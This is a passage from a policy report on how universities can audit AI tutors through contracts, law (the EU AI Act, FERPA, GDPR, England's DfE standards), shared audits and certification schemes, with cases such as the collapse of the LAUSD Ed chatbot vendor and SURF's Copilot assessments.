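The university's strongest response is to stop using the product, but this can be expensive. A customer that ends the agreement without cause immediately owes any unpaid part of its minimum commitment. The university is also unlikely to recover much money, since in most cases neither side's liability can exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

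The strength of this threat depends on what the university would do without the software. Vanderbilt could turn off the AI detector and carry on marking essays as before. A university that had replaced its economics seminars with an AI tutor would have to find seminar teachers in the middle of term. It should plan for this before it cancels the seminars, because afterwards the vendor will know that it can't easily leave.

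#### When the vendor disappears

Los Angeles Unified School District launched an AI chatbot called Ed in March 2024. Three months later AllHere, the company that built it, placed most of its staff on unpaid leave because of financial problems. LA School Report found that the district had to take Ed offline because AllHere had nobody left to supervise it. By then the district had paid about $3 million of a five-year, $6 million contract.

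The collapse left little public evidence of whether Ed had worked. A district spokesperson refused to answer questions about Ed's performance or say how many students and parents had used it, according to PACE's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals*. *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024) presents the case as an example of how hard it is for schools to keep control of data in AI projects.

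A former AllHere engineer named Whiteley alleged that whenever a student typed something, even just "Hello", the chatbot pulled in all the personal information the district held about that student and the student's family. The Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho will appoint task force after collapse of company* (2024) reports that he described his concerns to investigators from the district's inspector general. Alberto Carvalho, who ran the district, said the allegations disturbed him.

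If Whiteley was right, an auditor could have read thousands of Ed's replies without noticing the problem, because a friendly greeting looks the same however much data the software collected before writing it. The auditor would have needed to see what information went into each reply, or to talk to someone who had worked on the system.

The case also shows why a university should keep its own copy of the evidence. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days after an agreement ends, unless the law requires otherwise or the customer agrees to something else. This protects students' privacy, but it also destroys the logs if the university hasn't saved them. A company that has lost its staff may be unable to hand over the logs or delete them. Two years later, Education Week (2026) drew lessons from the case, including advice to involve several people in vetting a vendor and not to rely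 on word of mouth.

### When the vendor rents its model

A tutor company can't grant access that it doesn't have. If it rents its model through OpenAI's API, it has to follow OpenAI's Services Agreement. It also has to stop its own users from reverse engineering the service or bypassing its protections, and those users include the university's students and any auditor testing the tutor. The company might approve a test without realizing that it has no right to.

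The university isn't a party to that agreement and gets no rights from it. If OpenAI notifies the tutor company of a change, nothing in the agreement requires the company to pass the notice on. How much the tutor company can provide by itself depends on what the auditor wants:

| What the auditor wants | Can the tutor company provide it? |
|---|---|
| Conversations, with a version number on each | Yes, if it keeps them and protects students' privacy |
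| Standing instructions and its own filters | Yes |
| Results of its tests before each release | Yes, if it ran any |
| Name and version of the underlying model | Yes, at least in private |
| Notice when the model changes | Yes, when it makes the change or knows about one |
| Probabilities of the words in each reply | Only if the model company supplies them |
| Weights and internal calculations | No, the model company would have to agree |

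When a tutor company rents its model, auditors therefore mostly lose forms of access that an audit of teaching rarely needs. "The model belongs to OpenAI" is a poor excuse for withholding instructions or logs, since the company wrote the instructions and can save the conversations itself.

OpenAI's customers need its written permission to make public statements about the relationship, so a tutor company might have to ask before naming OpenAI on its website. It could still tell the university privately, and OpenAI would have little reason to refuse permission. The requirement slightly complicates Angela Chen's argument in *Why Schools Need to Ask Which AI Model Powers Their EdTech Tools* that disclosing the model requires "nothing except candor" from a vendor, and that parents should be able to read the disclosure without signing a confidentiality agreement. She is right that naming a model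 doesn't reveal how the vendor built its product.

### Good and bad reasons to refuse

Vendors have respectable reasons for limiting access, and student privacy is probably the best. Students tell a tutor about their failures, their health and sometimes their families, and someone could steal or leak each extra copy of the logs. Vanderbilt had a similar worry about AI detectors, because using one would have meant giving student work to a company whose privacy practices it didn't know. Privacy is a good reason to remove names, to keep the conversations on the university's computers and to let the auditor read 299 of them instead of 40,000, but not to keep the logs from the university altogether, since the students are its own.

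Trade secrets matter most for small companies. A tutor built on a rented model may owe much of its quality to a few pages of instructions, which a competitor could copy in minutes. Companies that make the models face a further risk, because Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary API access is enough to recover training data or to train a rival model on the replies. A vendor can reasonably ask an auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement, or to read the instructions at the vendor's offices without taking a copy. But Chen thinks a company that won't describe how its product behaves with a child is simply refusing to answer, and it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from knowing how often a tutor makes mistakes.

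Companies have a good security reason to keep the details of safety filters secret, because a student who knew what a filter blocks could get round it more easily. Security has little to do with whether a tutor explains inflation correctly. Companies can also make exceptions for people they trust. For example, OpenAI let METR's investigators use a model without its usual filters for hacking content, because the filters had interfered with their analysis.

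A vendor may also want to keep its test questions private, because published questions could end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being any better at teaching. But it can still show the questions to an auditor who agrees to keep them confidential.

An auditor has to send her questions to the tutor, which may expose them to the vendor. OpenAI doesn't use business or university customers' conversations to improve its services unless they agree. A tutor company with different terms could train on her questions, or read them in the logs and adjust the tutor's instructions to handle them. She should therefore hold back some questions for the next audit.

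## Which laws and contracts can open the system to an auditor?

A vendor that doesn't have to answer a university's auditor may still have to answer a regulator, or may have promised answers in its contract. The laws that apply to AI tutors give an auditor less access than she might expect, so most of what she needs has to come from the contract.

### Is an AI tutor "high-risk" in the EU?

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems it calls high-risk. EdLaw's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the current wording, lists four such uses in education:

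- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when those outcomes "are used to steer the learning process"
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

A tutor that notices what a student gets wrong and picks her next problem accordingly seems to fit the second use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) takes a narrower view. It separates summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a student improve. Only systems that contribute to a summative evaluation would be high-risk under the second use. The same economics tutor could therefore fall on either side of the line:

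| What the university does with the tutor | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Lets students use it for hints and for problems that adapt to their results | No |
| Receives a report with grades after each unit, which the lecturer uses in deciding final marks | Yes |
| Uses it to place new students in the beginners' or the advanced course | Yes |

The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and the final version could differ. A court might also reject the narrow reading and decide that a tutor that chooses what a student studies next is high-risk, even if nobody grades her on it. The Act explicitly mentions steering, and the draft includes "automatically steering or personalising subsequent instructional pathways" among the purposes of evaluating outcomes.

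Once a tutor influences grades, its vendor has few ways to avoid the Act's high-risk classification. Having a human approve the results doesn't change the classification. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, and a tutor that records each student's strengths and weaknesses probably profiles them.

The classification depends on the purpose the vendor states, so a vendor can sell its tutor for feedback only. If a university then uses the tutor's reports for grading, the university may take on the legal duties of the provider, the Act's term for whoever puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. In that case, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original vendor to give the university documents, information about known failures and access for testing.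 The vendor does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, and one sentence in its terms may be enough to specify that.

### What would a high-risk provider have to show?

*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text of the Act with the amendments marked. Under the Act, a provider must write technical documentation covering the system's design, tests and test results, and keep it for ten years. The system must record events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, whereas OpenAI's log service holds conversations for 30 days. But an "event" need not be a full transcript, so a provider might comply without storing what the tutor told each student.

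The documentation is mainly for the authorities. The university gets instructions for use, which have to include the accuracy the provider measured.

Nobody outside the company has to check any of this before the tutor goes on sale. For high-risk educational systems the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the provider compares its own procedures and documentation with the requirements and signs a declaration that it complies. It assesses itself again after a substantial modification. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with these other risks. The July amendments kept this arrangement. They also list the kinds of system that outside assessors can get approval to examine. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the list includes only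 biometric uses such as face recognition.

#### The date, and who can inspect

These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for education and the Act's other listed uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the new date and gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had been published by then.

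A high-risk tutor already in use on that date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, so vendors will have a reason to describe such replacements as minor.

If the same company made both the tutor and its model, as with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office supervises it. The Office can appoint independent auditors, order access to the system, inspect the company's premises and make it preserve data. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. National authorities supervise most tutors built on another company's model. A university can complain to a regulator but can't direct an investigation. The regulator would investigate whether the company had broken the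 Act and wouldn't assess whether students learned economics.

Two other provisions are more practical for an auditor. A company that builds a high-risk tutor on another company's model must have a written agreement with that company covering the information and technical access needed to comply. The amendments add fines for failing to do this.

The other provision lets vendors and universities use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, to detect bias in exceptional cases where no other data would do. But they can't pass that data to other parties, which may rule out sending an outside auditor a file that links conversations to students' disabilities. The auditor could instead write the analysis, have university staff run it and receive only the totals.

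### England's product standards

England has no equivalent law, but the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges. Universities aren't its intended readers, though they could borrow from it. The latest version, from 19 January 2026, asks suppliers to:

- support any claims about a product with "robust and transparent evidence"
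- record students' prompts and the replies
- test new versions or models for safety before release
- provide a formal way to complain about safety problems
- take responsibility for standards that another company in the supply chain has to meet

It also describes what a tutor should do in a conversation. By default, the tutor should start with hints or partial steps, ask the student for an attempt, and give a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. The tutor should also report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking for them. These criteria are clear enough to audit, since a judge who reads 299 conversations can count those in which the tutor gave a complete answer before the student tried.

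A tutor could pass that test and still teach badly, because Cao and colleagues found that immediate answers can work better than hints. The requirement to test new versions is about safety, so a vendor could meet it with a model that is equally safe but worse at explaining inflation.

The standards are guidance and describe no inspection, certificate or penalty. Vendors announce their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), whose platform for teachers has over 380,000 users, published a table showing how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the Department to develop the standards. *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*, by Rachel Urquhart of Oak National Academy, which makes an AI lesson assistant, presents Oak's tools as better than the standards require. Both companies' claims may be true, but EDDS Institute found that vendors'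 policies often had no working controls behind them, and it told Parliament that current assurance relies on vendors' own reports.

Vendors may also interpret the standards differently. The Department is working with Oxford researchers on a collection of examples showing what the standards mean in practice, according to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*. Until vendors agree on what a "genuine learner attempt" is, two with quite different tutors could both honestly declare compliance. A university that wants to hold a vendor to the standards should put them in the contract and define such terms itself.

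### Does student-records law give a university the logs?

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires consent before an institution discloses identifiable student records. Vendors usually receive them under an exception for "school officials". The US Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* gives four conditions for an outside company to qualify:

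1. It does work for which the institution would otherwise use employees.
2. It is under the institution's direct control in how it uses and maintains the records.
3. It uses identifiable information only for the purpose for which it received it, and follows the limits on passing it on.
4. It meets the criteria in the institution's annual notice about FERPA rights.

The second condition seems to give the university a right to the logs, because it would be hard to argue that a vendor was under the university's direct control if it refused to hand over conversations with the university's own students. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* quotes the official reasoning that outside providers qualify because they are "acting for" the institution, "not selling products and services". The law firm Troutman similarly concludes that the institution should handle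 subpoenas for student records instead of the vendor. Students also have a right to inspect their own education records, and a university can't honour that right if its vendor won't produce them.

But FERPA binds the institution. If the vendor refuses, the university has a compliance problem and no claim under FERPA that it can enforce against the vendor. The university may not have a useful contract either. The Department's archived *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that FERPA requires a written agreement only under other exceptions, such as the one for studies. AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors*, a column from the association of American registrars, warns that many vendors ask institutions to accept standard online terms instead of negotiating a contract.

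FERPA is therefore most useful before the university signs the contract. The university can point out that a vendor that wants identifiable records has to accept the university's direct control, and ask for the logs in writing. This argument doesn't cover the tutor's instructions or the vendor's test results, because those aren't student records.

European data protection law gives universities a firmer right. When a vendor handles personal data on a university's behalf, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it require a contract that lets the university, or an auditor it appoints, check how the vendor handles the data. The contract must also require the vendor to return or delete the data, as the university chooses, when the service ends. The audit covers only data protection, but the right to have the data returned applies to students' conversations, from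 which an auditor can learn a great deal about teaching.

#### New state rules

American states have been adding their own rules, mostly about permission and privacy. Saunders (2026), in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*, reports that parents must opt in before pupils at public and charter schools interact directly with AI teaching tools. Evidence about whether the tool works would make that choice easier for parents.

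California has barred technology companies from training or developing AI models on student data (Echelman, 2026, *Tech companies are selling kids' data*). A cautious vendor might cite a law like this to refuse when an auditor asks it to analyse conversations, so a contract should list quality checks as a permitted use of the logs.

California also passed laws on AI auditing in September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a state registry of auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls these the first such standards in the country. The laws aren't specific to schools. A registry may help a university find an auditor, but being listed doesn't give the auditor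 access to a vendor's logs.

### Seven contract terms

A university can write most of an external examiner's position into its contract. Existing contracts and laws contain something close to several of the terms it would need, but seldom the whole of any:

| Term | Closest existing example | Main cost to the vendor | Main cost to the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of logs, with identities removed | ChatGPT Edu lets a university download all its conversations for 30 days | Exporting them with a version number on each | Removing names and storing the files safely |
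| A test copy identical to the students' version | OpenAI's standard agreement has none, but the AI Act requires testing access in some high-risk cases | Computing power and support | Checking that the copy is identical |
| Notice of changes, and retesting | OpenAI owes notice only if an update materially reduces what the product does | Slower releases | About 25 hours of reading per judge for each retest |
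| A fixed version for each term | Some ChatGPT Enterprise users could stay on a chosen model until OpenAI retired it | Running several versions at once | Waiting for improvements |
| Freedom to publish | Accelerate's vendors joined its evaluations before they knew the results, and it promised to publish them all | Possible bad publicity | Possible embarrassment about its own choice |
| Duties passed on to the model company | The AI Act requires a written agreement for high-risk systems | Negotiating with a much larger company | Fewer vendors to choose from |
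| Handover of logs at exit | Contracts under the GDPR must let the university choose to have personal data back | Building an export | Protecting the data for years |

Random sampling works only if the vendor can't influence which conversations the auditor reads. The vendor can supply a numbered list of every conversation in the term. The auditor then picks 299 numbers at random, and the university replaces names with codes before she reads those conversations. The university keeps the key, so it can tell her which codes belong to students who write in a second language without telling her who they are. Software that removes names will miss some, such as the name of a student's sister, so a member of staff should check the sample before the auditor sees it.

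The contract should let the auditor send automated messages to the test copy. She should check for herself that the copy matches the system students use, by comparing its replies with those that ordinary student accounts get, as she would to detect a change of model.

A contract clause about changes to the tutor has to define what counts as a change. The definition should cover the model, the standing instructions, the filters and the way the tutor searches course material, but not cosmetic details such as button colours. The vendor should have to give notice of any listed change, even one it considers harmless.

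The fixed version is probably the most valuable of the seven, because it keeps earlier test results valid. It also saves money by reducing retesting. Each judge spends about 75 hours on retesting if the vendor changes the tutor three times in a term, but 25 if it makes all its changes between terms. The contract should still allow urgent safety fixes at any time, with notice within a day. A tutor company that rents its model can promise a fixed version only while the model company keeps that model available, so it should check the model's retirement date before signing.

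A fair compromise on publication would give the vendor 30 days to review the draft report. The vendor could correct mistakes and ask the auditor to remove trade secrets or security details, but it couldn't block the report, and the auditor would mark anything she removed. The auditor's contract with the university needs the same clause, since the university may also dislike the result.

Few tutor companies are big enough to renegotiate OpenAI's terms. A small vendor can still promise to name the model version, pass on notices within a few days, and get OpenAI's written permission for the auditor's tests. If OpenAI refuses, the university should be able to leave without paying for the rest of the contract.

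Vendors should hand over logs before the contract ends, because a vendor that collapses, as AllHere did in Los Angeles, may not be able to export anything. A weekly copy avoids this problem and takes little space. If conversations average 2,000 words, 40,000 conversations take up about half a gigabyte.

Whether a vendor will agree depends mainly on when the university asks. The university has the most influence while several companies are competing for the contract, and very little once its students rely on the product. An American university can also argue that its accreditor expects it to control the content and rigour of teaching it buys in, which is difficult if the vendor doesn't tell it about changes.

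### What if the university runs the tutor itself?

A university can avoid negotiating most of these terms by running its own tutor on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The business-school tutor that runs on campus hardware is an example of self-hosting.

This gives an auditor nearly everything. The tutor changes only when the university changes it, and she can copy the files to make an identical version for testing. She can read the standing instructions, the logs and the probability of each word, and inspect the model's internal calculations if she has a reason to. The university can also archive the complete tutor after a learning trial. If students do worse two years later, the auditor can run the old version beside the new one and compare their explanations, which a university can't do with a model that its vendor has retired.

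Downloading the weights doesn't reveal the training data, so the auditor may not be able to tell whether it included her test questions. The university still needs a trial to show that students learn more.

University staff now have to do the work a vendor would have done. They buy and maintain the computers, fix security flaws, write the tutor's instructions, filter harmful replies, decide what the tutor does when a student is in distress, and test each new version. Demand is also uneven. If 40,000 five-minute conversations were spread evenly over a 12-week term, fewer than two would be in progress at any moment. If 200 students log on at once the night before the exam, the university needs more than 100 times that capacity for one evening. A vendor with many customers can share its computers among them.

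In the EU, a university that puts its own tutor into service also becomes the provider, so if the tutor's reports count towards grades, the university has to write the documentation and assess itself. It also has the same conflict of interest as a vendor, because it holds the model, the logs and the marks, and could withhold a bad result. An outside auditor could easily get access but would still need the right to publish her findings.

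A cheaper option is to run the tutor's software and store the logs at the university but rent the model, as the developers of the programming tutor did with OpenAI's. The university controls the instructions, the course material and the conversations, and can choose a specific version of the model until the model company retires it. It gives up access to the model's weights, which an audit of teaching rarely needs, and its students' messages still go to another company. This is probably the better choice for a university with a few good programmers and no spare computing centre.

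## Who should carry out the audits, and who should pay them?

A contract can give an auditor the logs, a test copy of the tutor and the right to publish, but no existing organisation is well placed to both read the conversations and pay for the work. Universities should probably pay jointly for one audit of each widely used tutor. Academics would judge the teaching, technical specialists would run the tests, and an accreditor or regulator would make sure that universities acted on the results.

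### Four possible auditors

| Auditor | Competence | Independence | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing accreditors | Understand how universities control teaching, but have little experience of testing software | Universities pay them and can change accreditor | Low if added to existing reviews, which may be years apart | Strong over universities, none directly over vendors |
| A shared pool of academic examiners | Know the subject and the students, but need technical help | Good if universities pay, though examiners depend on each other's goodwill | Mostly academics' time | Can only advise |
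| Commercial auditors | Can hire technical specialists, but may not know the subject | Weak if the vendor chooses and pays them | Probably the highest fees | Can refuse a certificate |
| A public body | Would have to recruit or hire experts | Good towards vendors, weaker towards ministers | Falls on taxpayers or on a levy | Could fine vendors or ban products if the law allowed it |

Accreditors have a conflict of interest because the universities they review also fund them, and the new American rule will make it easier for universities to leave a demanding accreditor. A good safeguard would be to limit accreditors to checking that each university has a current audit from somebody else and has acted on it. This check requires no knowledge of language models.

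Academic examiners are the best judges of a tutor's replies, since an economist can tell whether an explanation of inflation is wrong and whether a first-year student could follow it. But an economist who criticises another department's tutor this year may find someone from that department judging her own department's tutor next year. A central office could reduce this risk by assigning examiners at random and never letting two departments examine each other. It should also calibrate the examiners' standards before they start. Universities would still share an interest in finding that the tutors work if most of them had cancelled seminars to save money.

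A public body could have the strongest powers but would be exposed to political pressure. England's government is commissioning AI tutors for schools, so an auditor who answered to the same ministers would be judging products that those ministers had promoted. A duty to publish every result would make it harder for ministers to hide a bad one.

### When the audited company pays

Commercial auditors have the most obvious conflict of interest, because a vendor that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. A company that reviews itself gets the lowest grade, and one that uses a second team under the same managers ranks just above it. Most outside audits of algorithms come next, because the audited company pays a separate organisation. The highest grade goes to an auditor who is appointed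 and paid by someone other than the audited company and has enforceable rights of access.

The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describe an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, often for less than it cost to take the measurements. For two years the researchers changed the system for 233 of the plants:

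- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had outside experts recheck a random 20% of the audit visits.
- In the second year they also paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported much more accurately, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

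The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. The rechecks would also be harder to copy for tutors, because two economists can disagree in good faith about a hint, whereas two experts who take readings from the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second judge who reread 60 of an auditor's 299 conversations would easily notice plain errors the auditor had missed, but might not be able to show that the auditor had been too lenient.

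In another part of the experiment, the researchers increased government inspections from about two a year to four. Preliminary results showed that the regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because any penalty was still several steps away. Frequent audits of an AI tutor could be equally ineffective if universities kept buying it whatever the auditors found.

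Brundage and colleagues list safeguards for cases where the audited company pays. The fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the auditor shouldn't also sell consulting to the company. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company, and people who move between the company and the auditor should wait before working on its audits. An auditor also shouldn't rely heavily on one client. Other industries often limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues worry that this may be too strict for auditors of the leading AI companies, because there are few such companies. The limit should be easier to meet for auditors of AI tutors, who have many more possible clients.

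Even with these safeguards, the auditor still hopes to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the industry to look urgently for other ways to pay for audits, such as through insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or business customers. They don't recommend any of these over the others because there is so little evidence on how well they work. For tutors, a levy would be fairly simple. If universities spent £10 million a year on a product, a 1% levy on the vendor would raise £100,000 a year for audits without letting the vendor choose the auditor.

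### What existing marks check

Schools and universities can already look for several marks on educational technology, but none of those described here requires a reviewer to test how well a product teaches.

Digital Promise, a US nonprofit, launched its Responsibly Designed AI mark in April 2025. According to Digital Promise's *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* (2025), it designed the mark with 39 people, including school district leaders, school staff and AI researchers. Officials in Chicago and Denver were preparing to use it when buying products. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI* lists what a company has to submit evidence of:

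- a public privacy policy
- a public security policy, with a plan for data breaches
- work to reduce bias, including two examples of bias that the company found and what it changed
- labels on AI content that users might think a person had made
- a way for users to override at least one of the AI's decisions

The review is reasonably careful. Digital Promise's (2024) rules for the program require two trained reviewers to judge the evidence independently, and a third joins them if they disagree. The company normally pays a fee to apply. The mark lasts two years unless Digital Promise withdraws it for cause.

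But the reviewers judge what the company sends them, so a tutor could teach students that inflation means falling prices and still meet every requirement. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI Certified Products* acknowledges that the mark doesn't endorse a product's efficacy and is meant to help schools choose which products to try.

1EdTech, a membership organisation for institutions and technology suppliers, relies even more on companies' own statements. Experts from supplier companies wrote its *TrustEd Apps Generative AI Data Rubric*, a questionnaire that suppliers fill in about their own products. It covers only privacy so far. 1EdTech reviews and publishes the answers, but only members can read them in detail.

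1EdTech also checks products itself for a separate privacy seal. Its *TrustEd Apps Data Privacy Rubric* covers what a company's policies state, for example whether they state that confidential data is encrypted. A reviewer can answer that question without checking whether the company encrypts anything. Suppliers can pay to join a scheme that gives them a yearly review and, as 1EdTech's *Join the TrustEd Apps Alliance* explains, a private meeting about how to improve. The meeting may well lead to better policies, but it means 1EdTech advises companies that it also certifies.

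EDUCAUSE, the American association for technology in higher education, gives its seal to companies instead of products. Its *Higher Ed Ready Program* describes a panel of university technology leaders who judge applications on six subjects, including transparency, innovation and customer success. Only paying member companies can apply, and the seal costs them another $5,000 over three years. At $80 an hour, that would pay for about 60 hours of an expert's time, which is enough to read an application but not to audit several products.

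### The Trusted Educational AI Standard

A proposal from January 2026 is closer to what an auditor of tutors would need. Syed (2026), in *TEAS*, sets out a Trusted Educational AI Standard with four requirements, all of which a system has to meet before a school or university uses it:

1. Verifiability: the tutor traces its factual claims to specific sections of approved sources and doesn't invent sources.
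2. Stability: it explains core knowledge consistently, however a student words the question and after the vendor updates the system.
3. Auditability: institutions can inspect its knowledge base and the reasoning behind its teaching decisions, and test it for bias.
4. Pedagogical soundness: it guides students with questions, adjusts its help to their level and refuses to do their work for them.

Syed insists that inspections must be possible through independent third parties, not only through tools the vendor controls. Governments could make the standard compulsory, perhaps with independent auditors similar to the committees that review textbooks. Syed points out that in medicine and aviation a company's word is not enough to establish that its products are safe, while educational AI has no comparable certification.

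The stability requirement would be useful, and an auditor could test it with saved questions. The teaching requirement is harder to defend, because a tutor that gave immediate answers would fail the standard no matter how much students learned from it. In the trial by Cao and colleagues, immediate answers worked better than hints.

The standard also defines what trustworthiness requires without yet saying how to measure compliance, as Syed acknowledges. An auditor wouldn't know how many false citations a tutor could give before it failed, or how different two explanations could be before they counted as inconsistent. Such measures are easier to write for something that stays the same, such as an exam question, than for a tutor's replies, which nobody can approve in advance. Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar (2026), in *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*, propose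 certifying AI-written exam questions one at a time and sending doubtful ones to a person. They tried the idea on 500 questions.

#### A test of the author's own software

Syed is the founder and chief executive of Metacog, an educational AI company, and discloses this in the paper. To support the standard, Syed tested a small language model combined with Metacog's software, which turns the equations in a course document into a searchable database. The small model scored 13.8 out of 15. Two models at least ten times larger, given the document but not the database, scored 12.4 and 11.6.

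The test used only five questions about one document, and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers. The judge didn't know which model had written each answer, but the scoring still favoured Metacog. To get full marks for citations, an answer had to point to individual entries in a database, and only Metacog's system had one. Citations accounted for 1.0 of Metacog's 1.4-point lead over the nearest rival. The test also didn't measure stability over time, because Syed used correct formatting as a substitute.

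The requirements could still be sensible, since people who build AI tutors know a lot about how the tutors fail. But Syed's company would benefit from a standard that rewarded detailed citations, so people without a product to sell should set the measures and pass marks.

### Who checks the auditors?

If a certificate helps to sell a tutor, vendors will look for an auditor who gives certificates easily. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight board for auditors of the leading AI companies, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new board would be a nonprofit, so it could pay its staff more than a government department could, but government would approve its standards. It could inspect auditors' work, fine auditors and take away their accreditation. Many of its members would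 come from outside both AI and auditing, to prevent either industry from capturing it.

They also propose an accreditation programme for auditors. Every auditor would need basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in a speciality such as cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, because universities already have many people with the right technical skills. The proposed specialities cover safety and security, so auditors of AI tutors would need a new one. An examiner might qualify by scoring 50 conversations and comparing her scores with those of an expert panel.

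One of their ideas is for the board to give a second auditor the same access and see whether she reaches the same conclusions. This would fill a gap in external examining, where Bloxham and Price had to set up a special study to find out how often examiners disagreed. A board that regularly repeated audits would always have a recent figure for how often its auditors disagreed.

In July 2025, ISO published an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's procedures for developing and using AI responsibly (ISO, 2025). It adds to the general rules for certifiers, and the national bodies that accredit certifiers can also use it. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that such a new market needs specific criteria for auditors' competence. This kind of certificate covers a vendor's management, so a certified vendor's tutor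 could still explain economics badly. IEEE, the engineers' association, licenses individual assessors for its own AI ethics mark and charges new lead assessors $999 a year.

Auditors that use AI judges also need those judges to be independent of the vendor's AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it audits may share its blind spots. Suppose the vendor's AI checker and the auditor's AI judge each miss 10% of false explanations. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of false explanations get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. The auditor should therefore choose a judge from a different company than the one that supplies the tutor's model.

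### One audit for 100 universities

Suppose 100 universities use the same tutor. Each could audit it alone, or they could pay for one larger audit together and each do a short local check. The hours in this table are assumptions, apart from the reading, which takes two judges five minutes per conversation:

| Task | Full audit at one university | Shared audit | Local check at one university |
|---|---|---|---|
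| Writing the rubric and calibrating judges | 40 hours | 100 hours | None |
| Reading conversations | 50 hours (299 conversations) | 500 hours (2,995) | 10 hours (59) |
| Testing fairness with matched messages | 50 hours | 150 hours | None |
| Checking the version, settings and course material | 10 hours | 50 hours | 10 hours |
| Writing the report and dealing with the vendor's reply | 50 hours | 200 hours | None |
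| Total | 200 hours | 1,000 hours | 20 hours |

The shared audit and 100 local checks take 3,000 hours, 85% less than the 20,000 hours needed for 100 separate audits. At £60 an hour, this cuts each university's cost from £12,000 to £1,800. The shared audit also has a 95% chance of detecting a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand, compared with 26% for a university working alone.

A shared audit takes fewer hours than separate audits once at least six universities use the same tutor. If the 100 universities were evenly divided between ten products, they would need ten shared audits, which would take 12,000 hours in total, 40% fewer than working separately. With 20 products, sharing would take slightly more hours than working separately, though the audits would be more thorough. Sharing also saves time when the vendor updates the tutor. Rereading conversations after an update would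 take 5,000 hours if all the universities did it separately and 1,500 with a shared audit.

These figures leave out learning trials, where cooperation may matter even more. Ten universities with 320 students each could together supply the 3,200 needed to detect a gain of 1.2 marks.

#### A Dutch example

Dutch universities already share privacy audits through SURF, a nonprofit technology cooperative with more than 120 members in education and research. Meulenkamp and Kappetijn (2025) explain in *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* that the members decide which products SURF's vendor compliance team examines, and that SURF always publishes the result. The team had ten employees when it began examining Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, in January 2024.

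The first assessment found four high risks to data protection. By September 2025 Microsoft had taken measures against them, leaving two medium and nine low risks, according to *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), which Privacy Company carried out for SURF. Microsoft's Kimmijser reports in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that a reassessment in May 2026 left the recommendation unchanged and that institutions can use Copilot responsibly. This suggests that a small team representing a whole sector can get a very large company to change a product, though the assessments don't show whether anybody learns from Copilot.

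SURF's assessments are only advice, and each institution remains responsible for its own decision. Eindhoven University of Technology, for example, was trying Copilot with 50 employees when the first assessment appeared. It decided not to offer Copilot more widely until its own privacy team had gone through the risks, according to Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot*.

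#### What a shared audit can't cover

A shared audit can go out of date without its users noticing. American universities use a common questionnaire, HECVAT, to ask vendors about security, privacy and AI. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* explains that vendors answer it and each university judges the answers against its own policies. Universities could find completed questionnaires through a central index until July 2025, when its organisers closed it because many of the answers were outdated. A shared audit of a tutor should therefore expire when the vendor changes the product.

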